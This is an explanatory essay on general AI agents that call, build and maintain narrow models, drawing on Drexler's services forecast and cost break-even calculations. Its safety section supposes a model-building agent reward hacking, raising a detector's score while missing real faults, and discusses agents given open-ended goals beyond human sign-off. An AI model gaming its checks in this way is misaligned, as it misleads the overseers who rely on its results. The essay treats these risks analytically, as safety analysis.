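# General language-model agents that call, build and maintain narrow models

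## What narrow models, general agents and automated model-building are

A narrow model is a trained model that does one task or a small family of tasks, such as ranking advertisements or detecting bearing faults. A general agent is a general-purpose language model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps toward an assigned goal. An agent can call an existing narrow model to get an answer, much as a programmer calls a library function. It can also build a new one by writing the training code, running it, studying the errors and delivering a finished model, which can stay in use after the agent has stopped.

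### One task, done four ways

A company that runs a few hundred motors and pumps might use vibration sensors on each one to warn it when a bearing starts to fail. Engineers call this kind of work prognostics and health management.

Traditionally, an engineer builds a detector by hand. She gathers recordings from machines whose condition she knows, labels each one healthy or faulty, computes features such as the energy in a frequency band, and trains a classifier on them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs match the labels. If faults are too rare to label, she can train a model on normal signals only and have it raise an alarm when a new stretch of signal differs too much from them. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*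 that such detectors transfer badly, so each signal tends to need its own model, and the upkeep becomes unaffordable in a large system.

A model can fit its training data perfectly and fail on new data, so engineers keep some data out of training. They use one portion, the validation data, to choose between candidate models, and leave another, the held-out test data, untouched until the choice is final. The separate test data is necessary because choosing a model is also a way of fitting the validation data. When an engineer picks the candidate with the best validation score out of a hundred, that score is partly due to luck, and only fresh data can show how much.

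It also matters how she splits the data. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) describe a known fault in work on CWRU, a widely used set of bearing recordings. Researchers cut the recordings into segments and put segments of the same recording in both the training and test portions, which inflates the accuracy. The company wants to know how well the model will work on a new machine, so she has to reserve all the data from some machines for testing. Chen and colleagues split their own data by machine wherever a dataset has independent machines.

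The engineer can start from an existing model. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a particular task. Fine-tuning a general model usually produces a narrow one. Chen and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned two foundation models for time series, MOMENT and Chronos-2, on each of their machine datasets. Developers also fine-tune small language models, which can run on modest hardware.

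A second approach skips training and asks a general language model to find anomalies in the readings. Liu and colleagues did this with simulated spacecraft telemetry. They rescaled the readings to whole numbers, cut the series into windows and passed the digits to the model as text. The model either pointed out the abnormal readings or predicted the next ones, and a large gap between the predicted and actual readings counted as an anomaly. The open-source models they tried did well on single signals, though worse than the best specialised detectors. On telemetry from several sensors at once, the accuracy of their alarms was close to that of random guessing.

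Stronger models do better on a similar task. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a numerical summary of 52 variables from a simulated chemical plant and asked which of six conditions the plant was in. They were right 64.67% of the time on average, compared with about 17% for guessing.

### Calling a model

If the company already owns a detector, the general model can call it, usually through a tool-call loop. Modular's *function calling* guide describes this loop in four steps. The developer's application first declares which tools exist, what each one does and what arguments it takes. To use a tool, the language model returns a structured request instead of an ordinary answer, such as the name of the bearing classifier with a machine number and a time window. The application runs the classifier. It then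 sends the result back as text, and the language model continues from there.

In this loop, the language model only sends requests to its caller, which runs the functions, as Posit's *How it works* page stresses. Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* adds that the application inspects and validates the request before it executes the function. The company can therefore refuse, log or limit calls without changing the classifier.

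*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement on 99 maintenance problems, with 39 tools that wrap published algorithms, from vibration thresholds to trained models of battery ageing. The best agent solved 80.8% of the problems, and most of the remaining failures were in planning and ordering the calls. The paper also tests whether running the tools matters, using five problems about remaining battery life. An agent with working tools succeeded in every run, but with equivalent evidence supplied as text to look up, it succeeded consistently on only one problem. Five problems is a small sample, but the gap is what one would expect when the answer has to be computed.

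In some systems, such as HuggingGPT (2023), the language model acts only as a controller. It splits a request into subtasks, sends them to other models and combines the results.

Adding a general model on top of a narrow one does not always help. Kim gave the same seven language models the verdict of a specialist, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) trained on separate runs of the plant. Their average accuracy rose from 64.67% to 77.43%, but the specialist alone scored 83.33%. On this task, the company would have done better, on average, to act on the specialist's verdict directly. This result has two limitations. Kim placed the verdict in the prompt, so the models never had to decide whether to ask for it. Kim also chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to make reviewing its verdicts worthwhile, which a company would be unlikely to do.

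### Building a model

In the fourth course, the general agent replaces the engineer. A model-building agent is a general agent that writes and runs code to train, tune or repair another model. It uses the same loop as before, with different tools. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of coding agents on machine-learning problems, describes the common pattern, in which the agent observes its context, edits a file or runs a command, observes the result and repeats. The harness is the code around the language model that supplies the tools, memory, work loop and checks.

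Chen and colleagues gave agents almost exactly the company's task. Each agent received a description of the problem, labelled data from some of the machines, a command line and a Python environment, and had two hours to produce a program that makes predictions. The evaluators then sealed the program and ran it on data from machines the agent had never seen. The agent could not access the labels for those machines or the scoring code.

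The model an agent delivers can be simple. For one dataset on the wear of milling cutters, GPT-6 Astra delivered a weighted average of five ridge regressions, which are linear models fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. This predictor contains no language model and takes about a tenth of a second per cut on one ordinary processor. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), the agent studies 250 labelled examples and writes an even simpler model, a readable Python function that sorts new cases into classes. The test data are kept outside the agent's container.

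A company whose agent calls the detector pays for the general model with every reading it sends through the agent, while a company whose agent builds the detector pays for the general model only during building and repairs. Between those times, the detector is a small program that processes readings without the general model. An agent can also build a detector and then call it.

### How classical AutoML works

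Software built models automatically long before language models could write code. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software searches a predefined space of models and settings for the combination that performs best. Well-known systems include Auto-WEKA, TPOT, Auto-sklearn and AutoGluon. Their methods differ, but every run needs a search space, a search method, a validation score and a budget.

The search space is the set of everything the software may try. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a search space of 14 settings, called hyperparameters, for a language model of about 50 million parameters. The number of layers can range from 4 to 24, and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0 to 0.5. Four settings are learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and another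 offers six patterns of attention. A program extracted the names of the settings from the training script, but the researchers set the ranges themselves.

For the bearing detector, the space would also include the choice of algorithm. The survey *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019) explains that this choice is usually treated as one more setting. The space then becomes a tree with the algorithm at the root, and the number of trees in a random forest is a setting only on the random-forest branch. According to *AutonoML* (2020), researchers in 2013 formalised the problem of choosing an algorithm and its settings together.

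The search method determines which combination of settings to try next. Grid search tries evenly spaced combinations, and random search picks them at random. Evolutionary methods mutate and recombine the better ones. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next, and *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) describes its core as a surrogate, a probabilistic model of how settings map to quality that takes little compute to run. The software trains a few candidates, fits the surrogate to their scores, and uses it to estimate how good each untried combination might be and how uncertain that estimate is. It then trains the combination with the most promising balance of estimated quality and uncertainty, refits the surrogate with the new result, and repeats the process.

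Each trial produces a validation score, which the software uses to compare candidates, and the search ends when the budget runs out. Ferreira and colleagues scored each candidate by the number of bits it needed per byte of unseen text (lower is better), and allowed five minutes per trial and 24 hours in all. The starting settings scored about 0.991. A Bayesian method called TPE lowered this to 0.9768 on average after roughly 320 trials.

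Neural architecture search is the variant that searches over network designs. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the problem as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the search space and $a$ is one design in it. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that give a design its lowest error on the training data. The left-hand part selects the trained design with the lowest error on the validation data. If $a$ stands for any combination of settings, the same expression describes AutoML as a whole.

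NAS-Bench-101, a well-known space for image classifiers, is an example of such a menu. Each design is a small graph with at most seven nodes and nine connections. Two nodes are the input and the output, and each of the others applies a large filter, a small filter, or a step that keeps the strongest signal in each neighbourhood. The software stacks copies of this graph inside a fixed outer frame. The space contains 423,624 distinct designs, and a richer space, NASNet, contains about $10^{35}$. Nobody can train every network in a space that large, so many methods share weights between similar designs or predict a design's score without training it fully.

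### What is on the menu

Even a space of $10^{35}$ designs contains only combinations of parts that people listed beforehand, and the software cannot return a design outside that space. White and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the space. A small space with many hand-picked decisions makes a good design easy to find, while a large space of basic parts takes longer to search but may contain something new.

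An agent that writes code is not limited to such a list. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works on Meta's advertising models and has an open-ended search space, since it can make any change to the model's code. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for YouTube's video-ranking model, where the agent may also rewrite the definition of success on which the model trains. *RecHarness* (2026) gives other examples of changes outside any grid of settings, such as redesigning a loss function, the formula for error that training tries to reduce. An AutoML system could have tuned the penalty in the milling-cutter predictor's five regressions, but its list is very unlikely to have included the quantity that Astra fed into them, a measure of vibration computed across three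 axes, raised to a power and accumulated over the life of the cutter.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) raises the question of whether agents that are free to write any code do more than tune numeric settings within a fixed design. If they don't, they offer little beyond older tools. An experiment by Ferreira and colleagues partly supports this doubt. An agent confined to the 14 settings scored 0.9904, worse than random search at 0.9873 (lower is better). When free to edit the training code, an agent running the same language model reached 0.9814, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. The latter is effectively level with TPE, since the 0.0002 difference between them is far smaller than the variation between runs. But a good set of settings to tune already existed for this problem. On the harder job of building predictors for unfamiliar machines, Chen and colleagues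 found the strongest agents well ahead of AutoML.

If agents can build narrow models cheaply, these models may soon become numerous and stay so. Would that confirm Eric Drexler's forecast that AI would develop as a collection of services, or would the models be tools that a general agent uses? Researchers can use theory to work out when a narrow model is cheaper than a general one, and therefore whether we should expect narrow models to survive alongside very capable agents. Experiments can compare calling a narrow model, building one and doing without one on the same task, though mostly on public data and within short time limits. Deployments show what companies trust agents to do with models that earn money, but the evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. Counts of published models can show how many there are and which were derived from which, but not whether a person, a fixed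 program or a general agent is using them.

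## The services forecast and two ways to read the survival of narrow models

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is a report of some two hundred pages on what very advanced AI would look like. It grew out of documents that Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shared with people working on AI safety between 2016 and 2018. The usual picture at the time, set out in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), was of a single machine that improves itself, pursues goals in the world and comes to outmatch everyone else. Drexler calls such a machine an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. He argued that AI was more likely to develop as a growing collection of services that could eventually do any task between them, and that this would also be safer. He called the end state comprehensive AI services.

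### Bounded services and optional agents

A service, in this sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The system delivers a bounded result within limited time and resources. Drexler's main example is translation, which ends when the system returns the translated text. Translating very well might require a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, law and history, and Drexler is content for the system to have as much as helps. A bounded task therefore doesn't require a small model or one with limited knowledge. The bearing detector of the previous section is both an AI service and a narrow model, while a general language model that translates one page is an AI service but not a narrow model.

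Drexler accepts that people will want agents, and he counts stable, task-focused agents among the products that AI developers will make. But he denies that developers need an AGI agent to get general abilities. In the AGI picture, the agent that uses skills also contains the machinery for acquiring them. Drexler instead describes some systems that develop skills and others that use them, which lets developers freeze and test the finished product before anyone relies on it. He compares the frozen product to a human expert who can no longer form new memories but is still an expert. Released software normally does not learn while in use. The bearing detector, for example, did all its learning during development.

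Drexler argues that if advances in AI make it possible to automate any human task bit by bit, they will automate AI research in the same way, because it is made up of human tasks. He lists these tasks: interpreting what a client wants, suggesting designs, asking for clarification, building and testing systems, monitoring them in use, assessing feedback and upgrading them. Each can be a service, and together they amount to a service that develops new services. Progress can then accelerate without any single system rewriting itself, because better tools help people and programs make better tools.

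In 2019 the available examples were mostly forms of AutoML. Drexler noted that people had to define the search spaces, and he expected new ones to depend on human insight for some time. Agents that now rewrite training code for advertising and video-ranking models have reduced that dependence.

Drexler also pictures all tasks laid out in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers some region. A request goes to the tile that covers it. If it falls into a gap, it passes to a second layer of services, which build the missing service on demand. These builders are broad tiles whose first use is slow and takes a lot of data and computation for training. A third layer, behind the builders, consists of still more general research systems. A model-building agent fits this description of the second layer well. The main difference is that Drexler expected the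 high-level builders to delegate to narrower services, while the agents in the previous section rely mostly on one language model.

Drexler expected specialists because subjects such as organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other. Learning them separately and in parallel is efficient, and merging the daily work of the two would gain little. A single black box that did both would still have to divide the labour internally, where nobody could see it. Drexler also found it hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system across all human knowledge could even mean, a claim that has aged worse than anything else in his report.

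The forecast is so broad that it is hard to refute until someone states what it rules out. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in his term is in effect equivalent to "general" in AGI, and that a full set of services would include one that coordinates the rest behind a seamless interface. He also offers the model both as a description of where AI is heading and as advice on how to build it safely. A defender can redescribe almost any general ability as a service.

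### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, and it does not discuss foundation models. Sympathetic readers who went back to it in 2023 took it to describe an economy where developers train a separate model from scratch for every task, and where automation starts with the tasks that are cheapest to automate and spreads slowly. That reading is a little unfair to Drexler, who did suggest fine-tuning a network from a neighbouring task, though he did not foresee that developers would start from the same model for nearly every task.

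One of the 2023 revisions used invented prices to show why this matters. Suppose it costs \$1 trillion to automate each task separately. Now suppose instead that developers can spend \$999 billion once on a general model and then \$1 billion on adapting it to each task. In billions of dollars, the cost of automating $n$ tasks is

$$C_{\text{separate}}(n) = 1000\,n, \qquad C_{\text{shared}}(n) = 999 + n.$$

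The two costs are equal for a single task. For ten tasks they are \$10 trillion and about \$1 trillion, and for a thousand tasks they are \$1,000 trillion and about \$2 trillion.

Sharing a model changes the pace of automation as well as the total. When each task needs its own model, firms decide on each investment separately and automate more tasks as they become richer. With a shared model, little is automated until someone has spent the \$999 billion, and then almost every task becomes affordable to automate at about the same time. The difference is less sharp for real models, because generality comes by degrees and an intermediate model can already do some useful work. The example shows only that a shared cost tends to concentrate automation in a shorter period.

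Two further consequences bear on Drexler's forecast. First, few firms can pay for the general model, so an economy full of specialised AI products could still depend on a few suppliers whose own models are general. Second, if most specialised models are modified copies of a few base models, a flaw in one base model can appear in products throughout the economy, although only a few base models would need checking for such flaws.

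If the general model can do all the tasks, why would anyone keep specialised ones? The prices above cover development and leave out use. A large general model costs more to run than a small specialised one, so once a developer has fine-tuned a model for a task it pays to compress it as far as the task allows. Translation probably allows a lot of compression. Running a company may allow none, because the job draws on so many abilities. (The next section, "When a narrow model is cheaper than a general one", does the break-even calculation.)

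Drexler expected specialists for a different reason, which is that knowledge and work divide naturally into loosely connected parts. That would remain true even if computation were free. If specialists exist only because large models are expensive to run, then a steep fall in that expense should make them less common. Both reasons apply at present, so the survival of specialists today doesn't show which one explains it.

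Drexler revisited the forecast in 2023. He thought its abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology now translated, summarised, wrote code and answered medical questions. He argued that generality still makes specialisation easier, because people can fit a general model to a role by fine-tuning or prompting it. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build directly than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. He also accepted that a single system with broad abilities weakens his argument that the AGI picture merely hides complexity inside a box, though he did not think this settled the matter.

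He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable than equally capable arrangements of task-focused agents. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and eventually function much like well-behaved general agents while staying easier to inspect and upgrade. The later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* takes the same position. It describes intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that have their own agendas.

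### How tempting are open-ended agents?

The forecast depends on incentives as well as technology. Drexler argues that buyers want particular results, such as a proof, a spacecraft design or a safe drive home, and that services can supply them all. He grants that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. But he argues that people can keep making strategic decisions, because there is usually time to choose and a system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer a person a list of excellent options. He adds that senior decision-makers rarely want to give up their authority.

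A reader who found this mostly convincing tested it in an essay about an imaginary pizza company. At first the owner makes every decision and tells the cooks to follow his recipe exactly. With a few hundred staff he can still control everything he cares about, but it takes most of his attention. With thousands he has to let other people decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health, and the company starts to behave as if it had aims of its own. If he wants a business empire, he gives up managing and invests in many companies, mostly rewarding them for expected profit without looking closely at how they earn it. Each step reduces the supervision he has to do, and none looks reckless.

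The same thing could easily happen with the bearing detectors. A plant manager might first ask an agent to retrain one detector by Friday, then a year later to keep the detectors working, and a year after that to keep the plant running. Retraining one detector is plainly an AI service. Keeping the plant running has no natural end, and it gives the agent a reason to care about budgets, staff and spare parts.

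Chess offers some support for this worry. For about a decade, teams of a human and a computer did well, and then the human became mostly a liability. If other work follows the same course, people will keep control of bounded services only for a while. But the essay also gives examples on the other side, such as a trading firm that finishes all its learning and strategic planning before deployment and then runs a program that only predicts the next number. Interfaces that people can understand also make a service easier to debug and build on, which can be a competitive advantage. The essay's estimate, a personal judgement not based on data, was that human-level services would arrive between a few months and ten years before broadly agent-like systems of that level, assuming fairly responsible developers.

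A blunter objection is that even if services do everything the productive economy needs, someone who wants more money has a good reason to want an agent that will earn it by whatever means it finds. Drexler singles out agents that maximise money as a particularly difficult problem, and he expected that people would build AGI unless someone actively prevented it. His claim that such agents offer no compelling value is best read as a claim about what society needs, not a claim that no individual buyer would want one.

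### Two readings of the same models

If narrow models turn out to be numerous and long-lived, the services reading is that this shows AI developing as many bounded services rather than as unified general agents. The infrastructure reading is that narrow models last because general agents and their operators use them as cheap, fast components.

The services reading fits what clients buy, such as a fault alarm or a ranked list of videos, each with a specification, a price and a test. Frozen models that do one job suit this market because engineers can validate them, replace them one at a time and find out which one failed. A powerful general model in the background is compatible with this reading, since Drexler allowed a service to draw on unlimited knowledge. So is a general model that builds the others, since he also forecast a service for developing services. An agent that accepts a commission,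 delivers a model and stops is providing that service. On this view, people and organisations keep the open-ended goals, and the general model is a very good supplier of services.

An advocate of the infrastructure reading would say that we should expect more narrow models as agents become more general. A more capable agent can build more of them, with fewer resources, for smaller and more unusual jobs, much as a better toolmaker makes more jigs that are each for a single cut. The agent has the ability to notice that a model is needed, design it and repair it when conditions change, and the narrow model is a stored product of that ability. On this view, the number of narrow models does not measure how general the agents are.

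The experiment by Chen and colleagues fits both readings. Their agents' assignment comes close to Drexler's automated research service, because they worked toward a bounded result with bounded resources and a two-hour limit. But in the milling-cutter case a single general model, GPT-6 Astra, took the place of the whole suite of separate research services he had listed, so the experiment can also be read as a general agent making itself a tool.

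### Five tests

The table gives five observations that would each be more likely under one reading than the other. Each cell describes a clear case, and real systems will often fall between the columns.

| Question | Clear case for the services reading | Clear case for the infrastructure reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the open-ended goal? | People and organisations, who give each system an assignment that ends | A general agent with a standing goal, which sets its own tasks |
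| Who selects, builds and repairs the narrow models? | Many teams, fixed programs and specialised tools | One general agent |
| What do we lose if we remove the narrow models? | Abilities that no general agent can replace | Speed and money, until an agent rebuilds them |
| Do the narrow models descend from a general model? | Mostly not | Mostly yes |
| Does one agent span many narrow models, with lasting memory and authority? | No, each job is separate | Yes, one agent looks after the whole stock |

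The instruction alone doesn't show whether an agent's goal is bounded. "Improve this model" has no natural end if the agent may keep going and find its own resources. A useful record would show when the agent has to stop, how much it may spend, and whether it may start a new task without asking. Readers of Drexler's report have disagreed about how broad a service's goal can be. Some count a system that writes a plan to cure cancer as a service, because it returns a plan and stops. Others think the goal is too broad for what he had in mind. They can point to his discussion of medical research, where he describes many systems handling separate tasks under human oversight and finds it difficult to picture developers treating the whole field as one task.

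Different people or programs can also select, build and repair a model. An engineer may decide that a plant needs a detector, an agent may build it, and a fixed script may retrain it every Sunday. Repair is probably the most informative of the three tasks, because an agent that notices and fixes a failing model month after month has taken over the engineer's ongoing responsibility, whereas a one-off build could be a contract job. The later section "Agents that maintain recommendation and advertising models in production" looks at how far companies have let agents do this.

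The removal test can give opposite results depending on how long we wait. A maintenance agent that loses its battery models in the middle of a task may fail at once, as most did in the small comparison by Li and colleagues. Given a day, a computer and the training data, the same agent might build a replacement. Only the second version tests whether the ability exists outside the narrow model, and the data have to stay available, since otherwise the experiment measures the loss of the data. The reverse test, removing the agent and keeping the narrow models, is also worth running. It would show whether the agent was only a convenience, in which case engineers would carry on without much trouble, or whether the models would drift out of date with nobody able to repair them.

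Descent is easier to trace but is weaker evidence. A fine-tuned model shares weights with its parent, and the publisher often records the parent. Astra designed the milling-cutter regressions, but they share no weights with it, so a family tree based on weights would not show the connection. Common descent is also compatible with the services forecast. Under the shared-cost argument, nearly all specialised products would come from a few base models, with no agent in charge of any of them. The data are covered in "What counts and family trees of published models show".

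For the table's question about span, an agent spans many narrow models if it can use what it learns from repairing one when it works on the next, and if it has permission to change them without separate approval each time. A thousand sessions of the same language model do not meet this standard if each begins with no memory and ends with a request for sign-off, even though they share the same weights and training. Readers of the forecast argued in 2023 over whether copies of a language model count as one agent. One side said that identical copies with no rival factions were already close to a single unified entity. The other replied that the copies did not coordinate with each other or pursue anything over time, and that each was still answering one request.

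### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should move someone between the two readings. Write $S$ for the services reading, $I$ for the infrastructure reading and $E$ for the evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid I)}.$$

The last fraction compares how probable the evidence is under each reading. If it is close to 1, the evidence does little to favor either reading, however solid that evidence is. The probabilities that follow are made up for illustration.

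Start at even odds and suppose we learn that many narrow models exist. We would expect this under either reading, so give it probability 0.9 under services and 0.8 under infrastructure. The odds become 0.9 to 0.8, and the probability of the services reading rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 53\%.$$

Now go back to even odds and suppose we learn only that one general agent builds most of the narrow models. Give this probability 0.2 under services, because Drexler stressed a diversity of specialised tools, and 0.7 under infrastructure. The probability of the services reading falls to

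$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.7} \approx 22\%.$$

Ten surveys that each find many narrow models largely repeat the same observation, so it would be a mistake to treat each one as fresh evidence. If we multiplied the odds by 0.9/0.8 ten times, the probability of the services reading would rise to about 76%, even though we would have learned almost nothing new.

A defender of services will say 0.2 is too low, arguing that Drexler forecast a general builder working to commission. Raising it to 0.6 and leaving the other number at 0.7 lowers the services reading only to 46%. The two sides can therefore agree about who built what and still disagree about whether a general builder would have been a surprise in 2019. The 2019 report supports a fairly low number, though perhaps not one as low as 0.2. Drexler did forecast builders of new services, but he expected them to coordinate narrower ones, and he regarded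 generality within one system as a challenge rather than a default.

### Can both readings be true?

The calculation assumed that exactly one of the two readings is right, but that may not be true. A plant might buy fault detection as a service from a supplier whose general agent builds and repairs every detector. The customer and the supplier would then describe the same models differently, and both would be right. One reading might also fit some industries while the other fits the rest. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, so it would be hard for him to insist that only one reading is right.

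We could add the mixed case to the calculation as a third possibility, with a prior of one third for each and a 0.6 probability of a general builder in the mixed case. (These numbers are invented too.) Learning that one general agent builds most narrow models would then put services at 13%, infrastructure at 47% and the mixed case at 40%. The probability of the pure services reading falls much as before, but that of infrastructure rises less, because the mixed case takes a good share.

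I think the objection is right about the labels, but it would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing left to find out. The five tests concern two things that can vary independently. One is whether the ability to create new abilities is spread across many separate systems or concentrated in one general agent. The other is whether the systems' goals are bounded. Drexler's forecast combined distributed ability with bounded goals, and the picture he opposed combined concentrated ability with open-ended goals. Chen and colleagues' agents combine concentrated ability with bounded goals, which was central to neither picture. A forecast can be right about the goals and wrong about the ability, and the tests can show this even if they don't settle which label is right.

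### Where safety work should look

If the services reading is right, much of the danger lies in how people combine and use services. Drexler warned that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and that bad actors would gain from them. Safety researchers would then test components separately, limit what each can access, and study what happens when one service calls another. Unusual calls can be a warning sign. In one of Drexler's examples, a system that organises food production would be expected to call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should raise an alarm. He also wanted competing systems to criticise each other's proposals, which depends on the systems being independent.

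If the infrastructure reading is right, that independence is the first thing to examine. If one general agent builds the bearing detector, the model that audits it and the test that both must pass, a blind spot in the agent can appear in all three, even though they are separate programs. The agent might also engage in reward hacking, raising the measured score without doing the intended task, so a detector with an excellent score could miss real faults. Even if the finished detector is simple, inspecting it reveals little about what else the agent did while building it or what the agent would do with wider permissions. Safety work would focus on the agent's goals, memory and authority, on logs of what it changes, and on tests whose data and scoring code it cannot access.

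The mixed case needs both kinds of work, and the terms of the assignment are especially important there. When a general agent has two hours, a fixed budget and no power to deploy its own model, people decide at the end of each job whether to deploy it. If a plant manager replaces "retrain this detector by Friday" with "keep the plant running", that removes the decision, even if every detector in the building stays the same.

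## When a narrow model is cheaper than a general one

Suppose the company with the motors and pumps must choose between paying a general language model to judge every stretch of vibration readings and paying once for a detector that does the same job. Let $B$ be the cost of building the detector, $g$ the price of one call to the general model and $n$ the cost of running the detector once. After $N$ calls the company has spent $gN$ if it uses the general model and $B + nN$ if it builds the detector. The two bills are equal when

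$$N = \frac{B}{g - n}.$$

Take some invented figures: \$2,000 to build the detector, one cent per call to the general model and a hundredth of a cent per run of the detector. Then

$$N = \frac{2000}{0.01 - 0.0001} \approx 202{,}000.$$

Suppose a narrow detector must replace about 200,000 calls to a general model, at a cent each, to recover the cost of building it. A company that checks 300 machines every hour makes that many calls in four weeks. If it checks them once a week, it needs about thirteen years and should probably keep using the general model. If the detector costs as much to run as the general model, it never pays for itself.

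### What happens when building gets cheaper

If an agent builds the detector for \$200, break-even falls to about 20,200 calls, and the company that checks its machines once a week reaches that number in under sixteen months.

The number of narrow models this adds depends on how many jobs lie between the old threshold and the new one. If the number of jobs with at least $N$ calls falls in proportion to $1/N$, a tenfold cut in $B$ makes ten times as many jobs worth a model of their own. If it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the increase is about threefold. A general agent that makes building cheap can therefore increase the number of narrow models, as the infrastructure reading predicts. $B$ should also include the agent's token bill and the cost of its failed attempts.

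### Two calculations with real prices

Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, calculated the break-even point for a hospital task, reading head-scan reports and recording how recent any bleeding was. They paid \$4.88 for GPT-4o to label 2,000 reports and \$1.17 to fine-tune Gemma-3-12B, a model anyone can download, on those labels. GPT-4o costs \$0.0024 a report and the fine-tuned model \$0.00016, so the fine-tuned model becomes cheaper overall after about 2,700 reports, or 900 a year over three years. On 100 reports labelled by radiologists, the two models scored almost the same (0.845 and 0.850, where 1 is perfect).

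This break-even is optimistic because the \$6 leaves out staff time, including that of the doctors who labelled the validation and test reports. Adding a hypothetical \$2,000 for staff raises the break-even to almost 900,000 reports. The running cost also assumes that an \$8,000 graphics processor (GPU) runs 4,000 hours a year and processes an estimated 4,500 reports an hour. Nine hundred reports would take it twelve minutes. A hospital with no other use for the processor would need about 1.1 million reports a year to cover the purchase price alone.

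A narrow model must make many more decisions to pay for itself when the general option is already cheap. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) compared Jev, a hosted model that picks among options the caller describes in words, with Laya, an open model that users can fine-tune. Jev costs \$0.016 per thousand decisions. Laya needed 4,000 labelled examples before Brom could show that it was no more than two percentage points less accurate than Jev. Training on them took 17 seconds. At an assumed five cents a label, the build costs \$200, the same as the agent-built detector, but Laya would need to make about 12 million decisions to break even because each one saves so little. Jev is not a general language model, and few calls inside agents are that cheap today.

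### Upkeep, delay and mistakes

The simple formula leaves out several costs. Over $T$ years at $v$ calls a year, the narrow model is cheaper if

$$v\,\big[(g-n) + L\,(e_g-e_n) + w\,(d_g-d_n)\big] > \frac{B}{T} + M.$$

Here $M$ is the yearly upkeep, $L$ is the cost of a mistake, and $e_g$ and $e_n$ are the error rates of the general and narrow models. Each second of waiting costs $w$, and the general and narrow models take $d_g$ and $d_n$ seconds.

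With the invented prices, upkeep of \$1,000 a year uses up the savings from the first 101,000 calls of every year, however little the detector cost to build. The amount of upkeep a model will need is hard to predict. Brom froze a classifier of news headlines and tested it across ten changes of year. Its accuracy fell by 2.6 to 36.6 percentage points in five of them, and in the other five it fell by less than two points or improved.

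Smaller models usually respond faster. Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications*, trained a 10-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one for a car-buying chatbot at Capital One. The 90th-percentile latency fell from 3.92 seconds to 1.69. Sometimes a time limit rules out the large model, as it did for an alarm-handling agent in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026), and then the price per call hardly matters. But small models are not always faster. Keegan Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, found that an 8-billion-parameter model took a median of 14.9 seconds per decision before fine-tuning, compared with 7.1 seconds for the hosted model it was meant to replace.

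The cost of mistakes can outweigh all other costs. The detector saves just under a cent a call, so if it is wrong one percentage point more often than the general model, any mistake that costs more than 99 cents cancels the saving. A missed bearing failure costs far more than that. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports results for a smaller and a larger general model on 40 tasks. Moving the agent to the larger model raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points in one set-up and 17.5 in another, for about three cents more per task. Only the first gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each extra success cost between 10 and 19 cents, so the larger model was cheaper for anyone who loses more than that on a failure.

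A narrow model can also be cheaper because it makes fewer mistakes. On Kim's simulated chemical plant, the narrow model was about 19 percentage points more accurate than the unaided language models, so if each mistake cost a dollar, its accuracy alone would save about 19 cents per verdict.

### The case for small language models inside agents

Unlike the bearing detector, many of the calls inside an agent need language. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that small language models should handle most of these calls. They count a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

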